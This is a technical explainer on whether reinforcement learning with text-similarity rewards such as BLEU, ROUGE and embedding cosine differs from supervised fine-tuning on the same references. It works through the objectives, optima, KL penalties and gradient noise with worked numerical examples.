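# Is reinforcement learning on similarity to reference texts only a noisy form of imitation learning?

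## What is being compared, and what would make one a noisy version of the other?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer requests well. For this later stage, they often have a collection of prompts, each paired with an example of a good answer, called a reference. The reference may come from a person or from another model, usually a stronger one.

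Imitation learning means learning behaviour from demonstrations. The simplest kind, behaviour cloning, copies what the demonstrator did in each situation. For a language model, this means learning to produce each next token of a reference text, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer can also use the same references for reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a formula measures how closely each one resembles the reference, and training makes the closer ones more probable. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) both train models this way on ordinary instruction-following data. This takes more computation than SFT, and it is not obvious that it can teach a model anything more.

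### One prompt, one reference

Take the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" with the reference "Yeast turns sugar into gas, and the gas lifts the dough."

SFT runs the prompt and the reference through the model and computes the probability of each reference token, given the reference tokens before it. The loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{SFT} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t},\, x\big)$$

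where $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the reference with its $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole reference, so the loss is also $-\log \pi_\theta(y^*|x)$. Suppose that after "Yeast" the model gives "turns" a probability of 0.05. That token adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. The update raises the probability of "turns" at that spot and, since probabilities sum to one, lowers that of "produces", "makes" and the rest taken together. Every token of the reference contributes a term of this kind. The model itself writes nothing during SFT. Even if its own choice after "Yeast" would have been "produces", the next prediction starts from "Yeast turns". Researchers call this practice teacher forcing.

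Reinforcement learning starts from the prompt alone. The model samples several complete answers, or rollouts. Three might come out as follows:

- A: "Yeast turns sugar into gas that lifts the dough."
- B: "Fermentation fills it with bubbles of carbon dioxide."
- C: "Yeast turns gas into sugar, and the gas lifts the dough."

A and B are correct, and C is false. A function called the scorer compares each rollout with the reference and gives it a number, the similarity reward.

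### The main scorers

The best-known scorer is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed in 2002 as a quick and inexpensive stand-in for human judges of machine translation. It works on n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words, usually with $n$ from 1 to 4:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

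Here $p_n$ is the share of the rollout's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with each n-gram counted at most as many times as it occurs there. The weights $w_n$ are normally 1/4 each, $c$ is the length of the rollout, and $r$ is the length of the reference. BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, a rollout of two words likely to be in the reference could get a perfect score.

Eight of rollout A's nine words occur in the reference, as do six of its eight pairs, four of its seven triples and two of its six runs of four. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.60. The reference has eleven words, so the brevity penalty is $e^{1-11/9}$, or 0.80, which makes BLEU 0.48. Rollout B shares no words with the reference and gets zero. Rollout C gets the highest score, 0.56, because swapping "sugar" and "gas" breaks only some of the n-grams and leaves the length right. In practice, Chang and colleagues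 smooth the formula so that a rollout without a matching run of four words does not get zero. They can also supply several references, and BLEU then uses each n-gram's highest count in any one of them.

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of measures for judging summaries. ROUGE-L, the most relevant here, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For rollout A that sequence has eight words, which is 8/9 of the rollout (precision) and 8/11 of the reference (recall). The harmonic mean of the two is 0.80, compared with 0.82 for rollout C.

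BERTScore replaces words by contextual embeddings, vectors that a pretrained network computes for each token in its surroundings. It pairs every token with its nearest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities, so that "bubbles" can earn partial credit against "gas". An embedding cosine goes further and turns each whole text into a single vector $E(\cdot)$. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

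$$R(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert \, \lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

Wang and colleagues use this reward with two encoders. The small one has 33 million parameters and processes only the first 512 tokens of a text. The large one has 8 billion parameters and handles texts of up to about 32,000 tokens.

The reference-likelihood reward scores the model's reasoning by how likely it makes the reference, rather than by comparing two answers. The model writes a chain of thought $z$, which the reference does not contain, and the reward is the probability or log-probability that the model then gives to the reference, for instance $\log \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)$. Without the chain of thought, the log-probability is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, and there is nothing left to sample.

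### From scores to an update

Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to maximise the average reward, usually with a cost for straying from the starting model $\pi_0$, the model as it was before this training:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[R(y, y^*)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The average runs over every text the model might write, far too many to score. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

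$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,y^*)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,y^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

and a handful of rollouts is enough for an estimate of the right-hand side. In words: for each rollout, take the update that SFT would make if that rollout were the reference, and multiply it by the rollout's reward. The scorer needs no derivative, which is why a word-counting formula like BLEU can serve. The rollouts have to come from the model as it currently is, and training of this sort is therefore called on-policy.

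BLEU is never negative, so taken literally this rule would push up every rollout with any overlap at all, the poor ones included, only by different amounts. The remedy is a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, which the method subtracts from each rollout's reward. As long as the baseline does not depend on the rollout it is applied to, the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged (the term $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$ is zero, because probabilities always sum to one), and a good baseline makes individual updates scatter less. Older methods train a second network to supply it. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses the mean reward of the rollouts for the same prompt instead, and commonly divides the difference by their standard deviation. With BLEU as the scorer, the mean of the three rollouts above is 0.35 and the standard deviation 0.25:

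| Rollout | Correct | BLEU | ROUGE-L | GRPO weight under BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.48 | 0.80 | +0.5 |
| B | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.4 |
| C | no | 0.56 | 0.82 | +0.9 |

The update makes A and C more probable and B less probable. The direction of training depends only on how the scorer ranks the rollouts. An eleven-word reference exaggerates the problem, though, and cosine similarity between embeddings would probably give B a higher score.

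The remaining term in the objective is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average, over the model's own rollouts, of the log-ratio between the current model's probability of a text and that of the starting model $\pi_0$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Many papers call $\pi_0$ the "reference policy" or "reference model", but the name is unrelated to reference texts. The penalty matters because any reward of this kind is a proxy, and The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, warns that optimisation against a proxy tends to go too far unless it is restrained. Wang and colleagues use a light penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and sample eight rollouts per prompt, each of up to 4,096 tokens.

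### Cheap references and commercial graders

The usual source of reward for open-ended requests is a reward model, a network that learns from human preference judgments to rate answers. Chang and colleagues note that training one requires large-scale preference data and a powerful model. Many references already exist; for example, the Tulu 3 collection, from which they draw their prompts, holds 939,000 examples from 18 sources. BLEU can also score answers up to 48 times faster than a reward model of 8 billion parameters. But they concede that for complex, open-ended tasks, a good reference can cost more than a preference judgment. Using references saves the most when somebody has already collected them or a strong model can write them.

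OpenAI has also offered similarity rewards commercially. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service that samples several responses per prompt, scores them with a grader the customer chooses and applies policy-gradient updates. OpenAI's *Graders* lists text-similarity graders including BLEU, METEOR, several versions of ROUGE and a fuzzy string match, and recommends them for open-ended answers where experts have written references in paragraph form. It also lists embedding cosine, but only for evaluation. In OpenAI's own worked example of the service, however, another language model grades the free-text explanation against the reference, instead of a similarity formula, and a string check grades the yes-or-no label.

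OpenAI is phasing out this service. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on May 7, 2026, and nobody will be able to create a new job from January 6, 2027. The only model the service can train this way, o4-mini, is due to shut down on October 23, 2026, so OpenAI will have no model available for reinforcement fine-tuning after that day unless it adds another.

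Other vendors offer something similar. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* (June 2026 version) covers o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. It includes a sample reward that averages a label check with the output's BLEU score against a reference summary. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, customers supply their own scoring code, which receives the model's answer and a reference answer and returns a reward, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*. Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning* describes a GRPO service that scores candidates against reference answers. None of these manuals offers evidence that a similarity reward beats SFT on the same references.

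### The sceptical claim

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that sampling adds only noise and expense. The reward is a fixed function of the rollout, which the model itself generated, and the reference, which SFT already uses. No person judges the rollout, and no test checks whether it is true. SFT gets a target from every token of the reference, whereas reinforcement learning reduces the reference to one number per rollout and applies that number to every token of the rollout, good or bad.

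With one scorer the sceptic is very nearly right as a matter of algebra. Let the reward be 1 if the rollout equals the reference word for word, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of the reference, $\pi_\theta(y^*|x)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y^*|x) = \pi_\theta(y^*|x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x)$$

For this one prompt, the expected reinforcement learning update under an exact-match reward is exactly the SFT update multiplied by a number below one. SFT computes its update from a single pass over the reference, whereas reinforcement learning gets a signal only when a rollout matches it. If the model gives each of the eleven words in the bread example a probability of one half, that happens once in 2,048 rollouts on average. BLEU and similar metrics give partial credit, so they provide a signal more often, but the sceptic sees them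 as only approximate versions of the same exact-match reward.

"Noisy" has a fairly strict meaning here. A noisy estimate is right on average but scatters around the right value, so more sampling improves it. Calling reinforcement learning on similarity a noisy form of SFT therefore means more than that it is inefficient. It combines three separate claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

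The claim of a common optimum is that, with unlimited data and computation, both methods would end at the same distribution of outputs. We can settle this on paper by taking a prompt with several good references and working out which outputs each objective favours. With most scorers, the two objectives favour different outputs. In those cases "noisy" is the wrong word, because more sampling would not turn one objective into the other.

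The claim of common information is that the reward adds nothing to what SFT already learns from the references. The claim is weakest on the scorer, which brings in information of its own. An embedding network has learned from a great deal of other text which phrasings mean the same thing, and even BLEU reflects its designers' judgment about how much word order and length should count. Rollouts also complicate the claim. The RLHF Book stresses that reinforcement learning from human feedback also shows a model which responses to avoid. A similarity reward under GRPO does this too, since it lowers the probability of rollout B specifically, while SFT never trains on rollout B. The sceptic can answer that rollouts come from the model's own parameters and so add nothing from outside. One way to test the claim is to keep the references fixed, change the scorer and see whether training produces a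 different model.

The last claim is that, in practice, the two methods produce the same model after a realistic amount of training but use different amounts of computation. This could be true even if their optima differ, provided neither method gets close to its optimum. It could also be false even if the optima coincide, because the methods take different paths from the starting model and stop along the way. Testing the claim means training both from the same starting model on the same references, then comparing the quality of their answers and what each has forgotten. Chang and colleagues caution that SFT and GRPO optimise so differently that a completely fair comparison is hard to arrange. In one pass over the same prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt, reinforcement learning processes several times as much text as SFT. A comparison at equal computation would let SFT make more passes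 over its references or use more of them.

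## Do the two methods aim at the same outputs?

For a single prompt, an exact-match reward yields SFT's update multiplied by the probability the model already assigns to the reference. A higher learning rate could cancel this factor if it were constant, but it differs from one prompt to the next. If the model assigns one reference a probability of 0.5 and another 0.001, SFT weights the two prompts equally, while reinforcement learning gives the first 500 times the weight of the second.

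*From Language to Programs* (Guu et al., 2017) describes this as the difference between a sum and a product. Its model translated instructions into short programs and received a reward of 1 whenever the program produced the right result. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the success probabilities over all training examples, while maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, maximises their product. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 adds almost nothing to the sum but doubles the product. Under an exact-match reward, reinforcement learning therefore gives the least weight to the references that the model is least likely to write.

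The exact-match reward stops working for long texts. Suppose a reference has 300 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.6. The model would pick the right token more often than not at every step, but the probability of the whole text would be $0.6^{300}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-67}$. SFT still works because it adds up 300 separate losses of about 0.51. With reinforcement learning, no practical number of rollouts would contain a match, so every reward and every update would be zero. GRPO doesn't help, because it compares rollouts with each other and they would all have the same score.

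### Putting the logarithm back

Write $p$ for the probability of success on a prompt, which under exact match is the probability of the reference. SFT maximises $\log p$ and reinforcement learning maximises $p$. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, work out what lies between the two by writing the logarithm as a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

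Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent rollouts all fail. Its complement, the probability that at least one of them succeeds, goes by the name pass@k. Taking gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p = \nabla\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla\,\text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning follows only the first term. This is why Tajwar and colleagues call it a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood.

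The error in this approximation comes from the missing terms rather than from noise, so the phrase does not support the sceptic. The series expands around $p = 1$, so the first term approximates the whole series well only when the model nearly always succeeds. Maximum likelihood gives a prompt 1.1 times the weight that reinforcement learning does at $p = 0.9$, and 100 times the weight at $p = 0.01$. Extra rollouts make the estimate of the first term more accurate, but they do not add the missing terms.

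As a remedy, Tajwar and colleagues propose MaxRL, a small change to the update. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the updates from the successful rollouts and divides by the number of all rollouts, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of successes. The expected update then contains the first $N$ terms of the series (one fewer with the baseline they use in practice), so a larger $N$ brings the objective itself closer to maximum likelihood. For a prompt with $p = 0.01$, if the weight is 1 under ordinary reinforcement learning, it is 100 under maximum likelihood. Under MaxRL it is about 15 with 16 rollouts and about 72 with 128. Under GRPO it is about 10, because dividing by the standard deviation also favours hard prompts. However, GRPO's weight rises again as $p$ approaches 1, and more rollouts do not bring it closer to maximum likelihood.

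Tajwar and colleagues tested this on image classification, where the reference is a single label and exact maximum likelihood is easy to compute. The plain policy gradient started from a low success rate and made no meaningful progress, even with very many rollouts per image. With enough rollouts, MaxRL came close to ordinary cross-entropy training.

MaxRL is of little use, though, when the reference text is visible. It still needs at least one successful sample, and the model will never reproduce the 300-token reference by sampling, while SFT already computes $\log p$ exactly in a single pass. Estimating the logarithm from samples makes sense when the model cannot compute it directly, for instance because it reasons before answering. Reference-likelihood rewards also address that case.

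### Several good answers to one prompt

Developers who use similarity rewards do not ask for an exact match, and most open-ended prompts have more than one good answer. Suppose that people answer "How should I keep fresh herbs?" in three ways:

- A (probability 0.40): "Stand the stems in a glass of water."
- B (probability 0.35): "Wrap them in a damp paper towel and refrigerate."
- C (probability 0.25): "Roll them in a moist cloth and put them in the fridge."

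Suppose also that the scorer gives a similarity of 0.8 between B and C, 0.2 between A and either of them, and 1 between any text and itself.

Averaged over many such answers, the SFT loss is $-\sum_{y^*} p(y^*) \log \pi_\theta(y^*)$, where $p(y^*)$ is now the share of people who give answer $y^*$. This equals the entropy of $p$, which training cannot change, plus the divergence $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is zero only when the model's distribution matches $p$. An SFT model at its optimum therefore writes A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. If it is set to always produce its most probable answer (greedy decoding), it writes A every time.

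For reinforcement learning, what counts is each output's average similarity to the references:

$$\bar{s}(y) = \sum_{y^*} p(y^*)\, R(y, y^*)$$

For B this is 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.63. C scores 0.61. A scores only 0.52, even though it is the most common reference, because B and C have little similarity to it. A model that writes all three in the SFT proportions scores 0.58 on average. A mixture's score is the weighted average of its outputs' scores, so it can't be higher than the score of its best output. Without a KL penalty, the optimum is therefore to write B every time.

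The model may also write something that is not among the references. Let D be "Keep them damp and cool", with a similarity of 0.7 to each of the three references. Its average of 0.70 is higher than the average for A, B or C. If the model can produce D, then D is the consensus output and training on similarity favours it, whereas SFT at its optimum gives it a probability of zero. We can't tell from the scores whether D is a better answer than A, B or C.

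The sceptic's algebra for the exact-match reward is also weaker when a prompt has several references. The expected reward is then 0.40 times the probability of A, plus 0.35 times that of B and 0.25 times that of C, which is highest when the model always writes A. SFT maximises the same weighted sum with the logarithm of each probability, which is highest when the model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The two objectives therefore have different optimal output probabilities, even though they agree on the direction of each single update.

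Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this collapse onto the best-scoring text follows from the objective for any reward, so neither perfect exploration nor a reward that perfectly captured human preferences would prevent it. If several texts tie for the best score, any split of the probability among them is optimal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in practice training will converge on one of them. The expected update for each output is its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, so the likelier of two equally good outputs gains faster. On a small grid with four equally rewarding regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one, despite an exploration bonus.

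Sinha and colleagues describe the growth of this gap as exponential, which seems too strong for exact ties. As the worse outputs disappear, the advantage of the good ones shrinks towards zero and the gap widens ever more slowly. Their correction divides each reward by the output's frequency, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In the herb example, each of the four answers would have a probability between 0.21 and 0.28. The outputs stay varied but don't match the proportions of the references, which would take a different kind of reward.

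### An old idea from machine translation

Choosing the output with the highest average similarity is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Kumar and Byrne (2004) brought it from speech recognition to machine translation in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*. Their ideal decoder minimises the expected loss (for instance, one minus BLEU) under the true distribution of human-quality translations. It picks the translation closest on average to all the likely ones, which they call a consensus translation. Nobody has the true distribution, so they took the 1,000 best candidates from an existing translation system and used that system's probabilities instead. They also noted that if the loss treats every mismatch as equally bad, the rule picks the most probable translation, just as the exact-match reward leads to A above. They called this loss very harsh because it penalises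 good translations that differ from the reference as much as poor ones.

The same rule is used in current practice. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out that majority voting, which samples many answers to a question and picks the most common final answer, is minimum Bayes risk decoding with exact match as the similarity. For longer outputs, there may be no most common answer. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found that 1,000 samples from a translation model were often all different, so counting them could not distinguish even an empty translation from the rest. But the samples shared features with one another and with the human reference, so average similarity could still distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

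Reinforcement learning on similarity can therefore be understood as training a model to write directly what minimum Bayes risk decoding would select, with real references in place of the model's own samples. One could instead train with SFT, keep the full distribution, and look for the consensus only when an answer is needed. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample several texts, compare every pair and keep the most central one. From A, B and C, this procedure would select B. But it could select D only if the model had sampled D, and it has to repeat the sampling for every request, whereas reinforcement learning does the extra computation once, during training.

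When the scorer is the cosine similarity between embeddings, each output and reference is represented by a vector scaled to length one. An output's expected reward is the dot product of its vector with the probability-weighted mean of the reference vectors, so the consensus is the text whose vector points most nearly in the direction of that mean. The expected reward depends on the references only through their mean. Two sets of references with the same mean would therefore produce the same optimum even if they were spread out quite differently, while SFT would produce two different models.

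### Keeping more than one answer

The KL penalty changes this optimum considerably. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the result in a few lines. Differentiate the penalised objective with respect to the probability of each text, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the result to zero. This gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \bar{s}(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, or

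$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(\bar{s}(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is the starting model, tilted towards outputs with high average similarity. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the starting model gives A to D probabilities of 0.38, 0.33, 0.24 and 0.05, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The exponential multiplies A by 181, B by 545, C by 446 and D by 1,097. After normalisation, the probabilities are about 0.17, 0.44, 0.26 and 0.13. B is now the most probable answer, although D scores higher, because D started at only 0.05. With $\beta = 1$ the probabilities barely change, and with $\beta = 0.01$ the model writes D 99% of the time. At 0.001, the coefficient that Wang and colleagues use, an advantage of 0.01 in average similarity would multiply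 the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A penalty this small does not prevent the collapse at the optimum, though a training run of ordinary length would probably end well before reaching the optimum.

Another way to keep several answers is to bring back the logarithm. MaxRL handles only rewards of 0 or 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to graded rewards by treating every possible threshold as a pass mark. The expected reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold $h$, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Their method, TailRL, averages the logarithm of that probability instead:

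$$J = \int_0^1 \log \Pr\big(R(y,y^*) > h\big)\, dh$$

If each pair of prompt and reference counts as a separate training example, the optimal probabilities for the herb question are about 0.29 for A, 0.28 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.24 for D, the compromise. None of the three references can fall to zero. For example, only C itself scores above 0.8 against reference C, so giving C zero probability would make the logarithm for that reference minus infinity.

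Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with direct supervision on a task where the model predicts a box around an object in a photograph and the reward is the box's overlap with a reference box. The set of possible boxes was small enough to compute the objective exactly. TailRL placed more boxes correctly than the best supervised loss at two standards of accuracy, and its average overlap was comparable. A sampled version of TailRL with 16 rollouts per image also beat GRPO with 1,024. So a similarity reward can compete with direct supervision, at least on this task, if the objective contains a logarithm. But a box has only four coordinates, so the result may not carry over to text.

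### Reaching the same target by supervised learning

A similarity score can also shape training without any rollouts. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, proposed a method known as RAML that begins by defining a target distribution around each reference:

$$q(y|y^*) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\big(R(y,y^*)/\tau\big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how far the distribution spreads. RAML then draws texts from $q$ and applies ordinary SFT to them, as if they were references. Norouzi and colleagues prove that, for one reference, $q$ is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. An entropy bonus rewards spread-out probabilities, and amounts to a KL penalty towards a model that gives every text equal probability. The two methods minimise the KL divergence between the model and $q$ in opposite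 directions. RAML averages over texts drawn from $q$, whereas reinforcement learning averages over the model's own texts. If the model cannot represent $q$ exactly, RAML heavily penalises it for giving little probability to any text that is likely under $q$, while reinforcement learning heavily penalises it for writing texts that are unlikely under $q$.

Norouzi and colleagues mostly used negative edit distance as the reward. Edit distance is the number of tokens that have to change to turn one text into another. This reward makes it easy to sample from $q$, by choosing a distance first and then a random text at that distance. By their count, a reference of 11 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has over a million variants one edit away, so even at a temperature of 0.08, sampling is more likely to produce one of these variants than the original. RAML did better than plain maximum likelihood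 on speech recognition and machine translation, and it did best at settings where the model rarely trained on the unaltered reference.

Here the scorer clearly changed what the model learned, which counts against the view that similarity adds nothing to SFT. But the model learned it from supervised updates on a fixed target, which avoided the computation needed to sample from a changing model. For a scorer like edit distance, the sceptic can accept the new objective and still see no need for reinforcement learning. An embedding score is harder to use this way because it is difficult to sample texts in proportion to it.

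With several references, the shared target breaks down. RAML builds a distribution around each reference and averages the distributions. Reinforcement learning averages the similarities first and takes the exponential afterwards, which favours compromises. If A to D are the only possible texts, the optima for the herb question are:

| Training objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
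| Exact-match reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Similarity with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Similarity with entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| TailRL | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| RAML, τ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

RAML stays close to SFT and moves only a little probability to D. With the same scorer and temperature, the entropy bonus makes D the most likely answer.

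### SFT and reinforcement learning as settings of one objective

Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, go further and fit SFT, RAML and a form of policy gradient into one formula. They introduce an auxiliary distribution $q$ over texts and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[R(y,y^*)\big] - \alpha\, D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \tau H(q)$$

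where $H$ is the entropy. (They write $\beta$ for the weight that appears here as $\tau$.) Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the best $q$ for the current model, which is proportional to $\exp\big((\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y) + R(y,y^*))/(\alpha+\tau)\big)$. The second applies SFT to texts drawn from that $q$.

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the model's own probabilities drop out of $q$, and the formula becomes RAML. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, it becomes softmax policy gradient, in which the model's probabilities and the reward both determine which texts it trains on. Here the KL term is relative to the current model rather than the starting model, so nothing keeps the model close to the starting model over many rounds. Each round reweights the model's probabilities by the reward, and the effect accumulates. With one reference and unlimited capacity, ten rounds at $\alpha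 = 1$ give the same model as a KL penalty relative to the starting model with $\beta = 0.1$, and further rounds move the model closer to the reference itself.

To obtain SFT, Tan and colleagues let $\alpha$ approach zero, set $\tau$ to 1, and give an exact match a reward of 1 and every other text a reward of minus infinity. The infinite penalty is needed because, if other texts received 0, the reference would have only $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of any other string, and the other strings together would far outweigh it. SFT therefore belongs to the same family as reinforcement learning on similarity, at an extreme setting that gives every deviation from the reference an infinite penalty. But BLEU and cosine similarity are not noisy versions of that setting, because they give nearly full marks to a sentence with one changed word, while SFT's implied reward penalises it infinitely. Tan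 and colleagues report better translation and summarisation from a schedule that starts near SFT and gradually loosens the reward.

### When each prompt has only one reference

The sceptic's view is favoured when each prompt has a single reference, as in most collections. The text most similar to that reference is the reference itself, so without a KL penalty the optimum of a similarity reward is to reproduce it word for word. SFT has the same optimum. Given unlimited capacity and computation, both methods would memorise the training set, and the herb example would never arise.

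Some scorers can give a perfect score to a text that differs from the reference. Wang and colleagues' smaller encoder reads only the first 512 tokens, so any text that matches a longer reference up to that point gets a perfect score, regardless of how it continues.

A KL penalty can rule out memorisation altogether. The 300-token reference from earlier has a starting probability of $3 \times 10^{-67}$. If the model's usual answers have a similarity of 0.5 to it, the reference becomes more likely than those answers at the optimum only if $\exp(0.5/\beta)$ exceeds about $4 \times 10^{66}$, which requires a $\beta$ below roughly 0.003. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model would not learn to recite the reference however long it trained. It would keep to texts that were already reasonably likely and shift towards the more similar ones. SFT normally has no such penalty, and only early stopping keeps the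 model from memorising the reference.

Developers do stop early, often after one to three passes over the data, and they care about prompts outside the training set, where the model has to generalise. A training set may contain hundreds of questions about storing food, each with one answer in one person's style. If the model has not memorised each answer, then for a new question about storing food, those answers act like several references for the same prompt, as in the herb example. SFT then pushes the model towards the mixture of those answers, while a similarity reward pushes it towards their consensus.

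## How much noisier is one score per text than a target for every token?

Training usually stops before either method reaches its optimum, so the accuracy of each update also matters. SFT computes its update exactly for each reference, while reinforcement learning estimates its update from a handful of rollouts.

### The update at one token

At every position, the network produces one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The two methods change the logits in very similar ways:

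$$\Delta z_t^{SFT} \propto e_{y^*_t} - \pi_t, \qquad \Delta z_t^{RL} \propto \big(R(y,y^*) - b\big)\big(e_{y_t} - \pi_t\big)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_y$ is a one-hot vector (1 for token $y$ and 0 for all others), and $b$ is the baseline. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) compares the two formulas and describes the sampled word as a surrogate target that replaces the reference word. The score of the whole text determines whether training makes the sampled word more or less likely.

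Take the bread example again. After "Yeast", the model gives "turns" a probability of 0.05. Suppose it gives "produces" 0.40 and all other tokens together 0.55. The changes to the logits, before multiplying by the learning rate, are:

| Update | "turns" | "produces" | All others, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.95 | −0.40 | −0.55 |
| RL, samples "produces", text 0.2 above baseline | −0.01 | +0.12 | −0.11 |
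| RL, samples "produces", text 0.2 below baseline | +0.01 | −0.12 | +0.11 |
| RL, samples "turns", text 0.2 above baseline | +0.19 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

The last row is the SFT update multiplied by 0.2. The two rows above it differ only in sign, and the sign may be unrelated to the choice of "produces". Even if the word is a good choice here, a poor second half could make the update discourage it.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus its baseline, and GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). Rollout C, "Yeast turns gas into sugar, and the gas lifts the dough", had a GRPO weight of +0.9 under BLEU. The update therefore encourages the misplaced "gas" and "sugar" as strongly as the correct words around them.

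### A text of 400 coin flips

A toy case shows how much noise this adds. Suppose a text has $T$ positions, and at each one the model chooses between a better and a worse token with equal probability. Let $a_t$ be +1 for the better token and −1 for the worse one, and let the score be the mean, $R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j a_j$. The expected score is zero, so the right baseline is also zero. Apart from a constant factor, the push towards the better token at position $t$ is

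$$a_t R = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j \neq t} a_t a_j$$

The first term is the signal, which is the same in every rollout. The second term is noise from the other tokens, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{T-1}/T$. Averaging over $N$ rollouts divides this standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$, so it equals the signal when $N = T - 1$.

A 400-token text therefore needs about 400 rollouts. Wang and colleagues sample eight per prompt, so the noise is seven times the signal. At that level, the update for each token goes in the wrong direction about 44% of the time. With 16 rollouts, the noise is still five times the signal. SFT on a reference made up of the better tokens moves all 400 positions in the right direction in a single pass.

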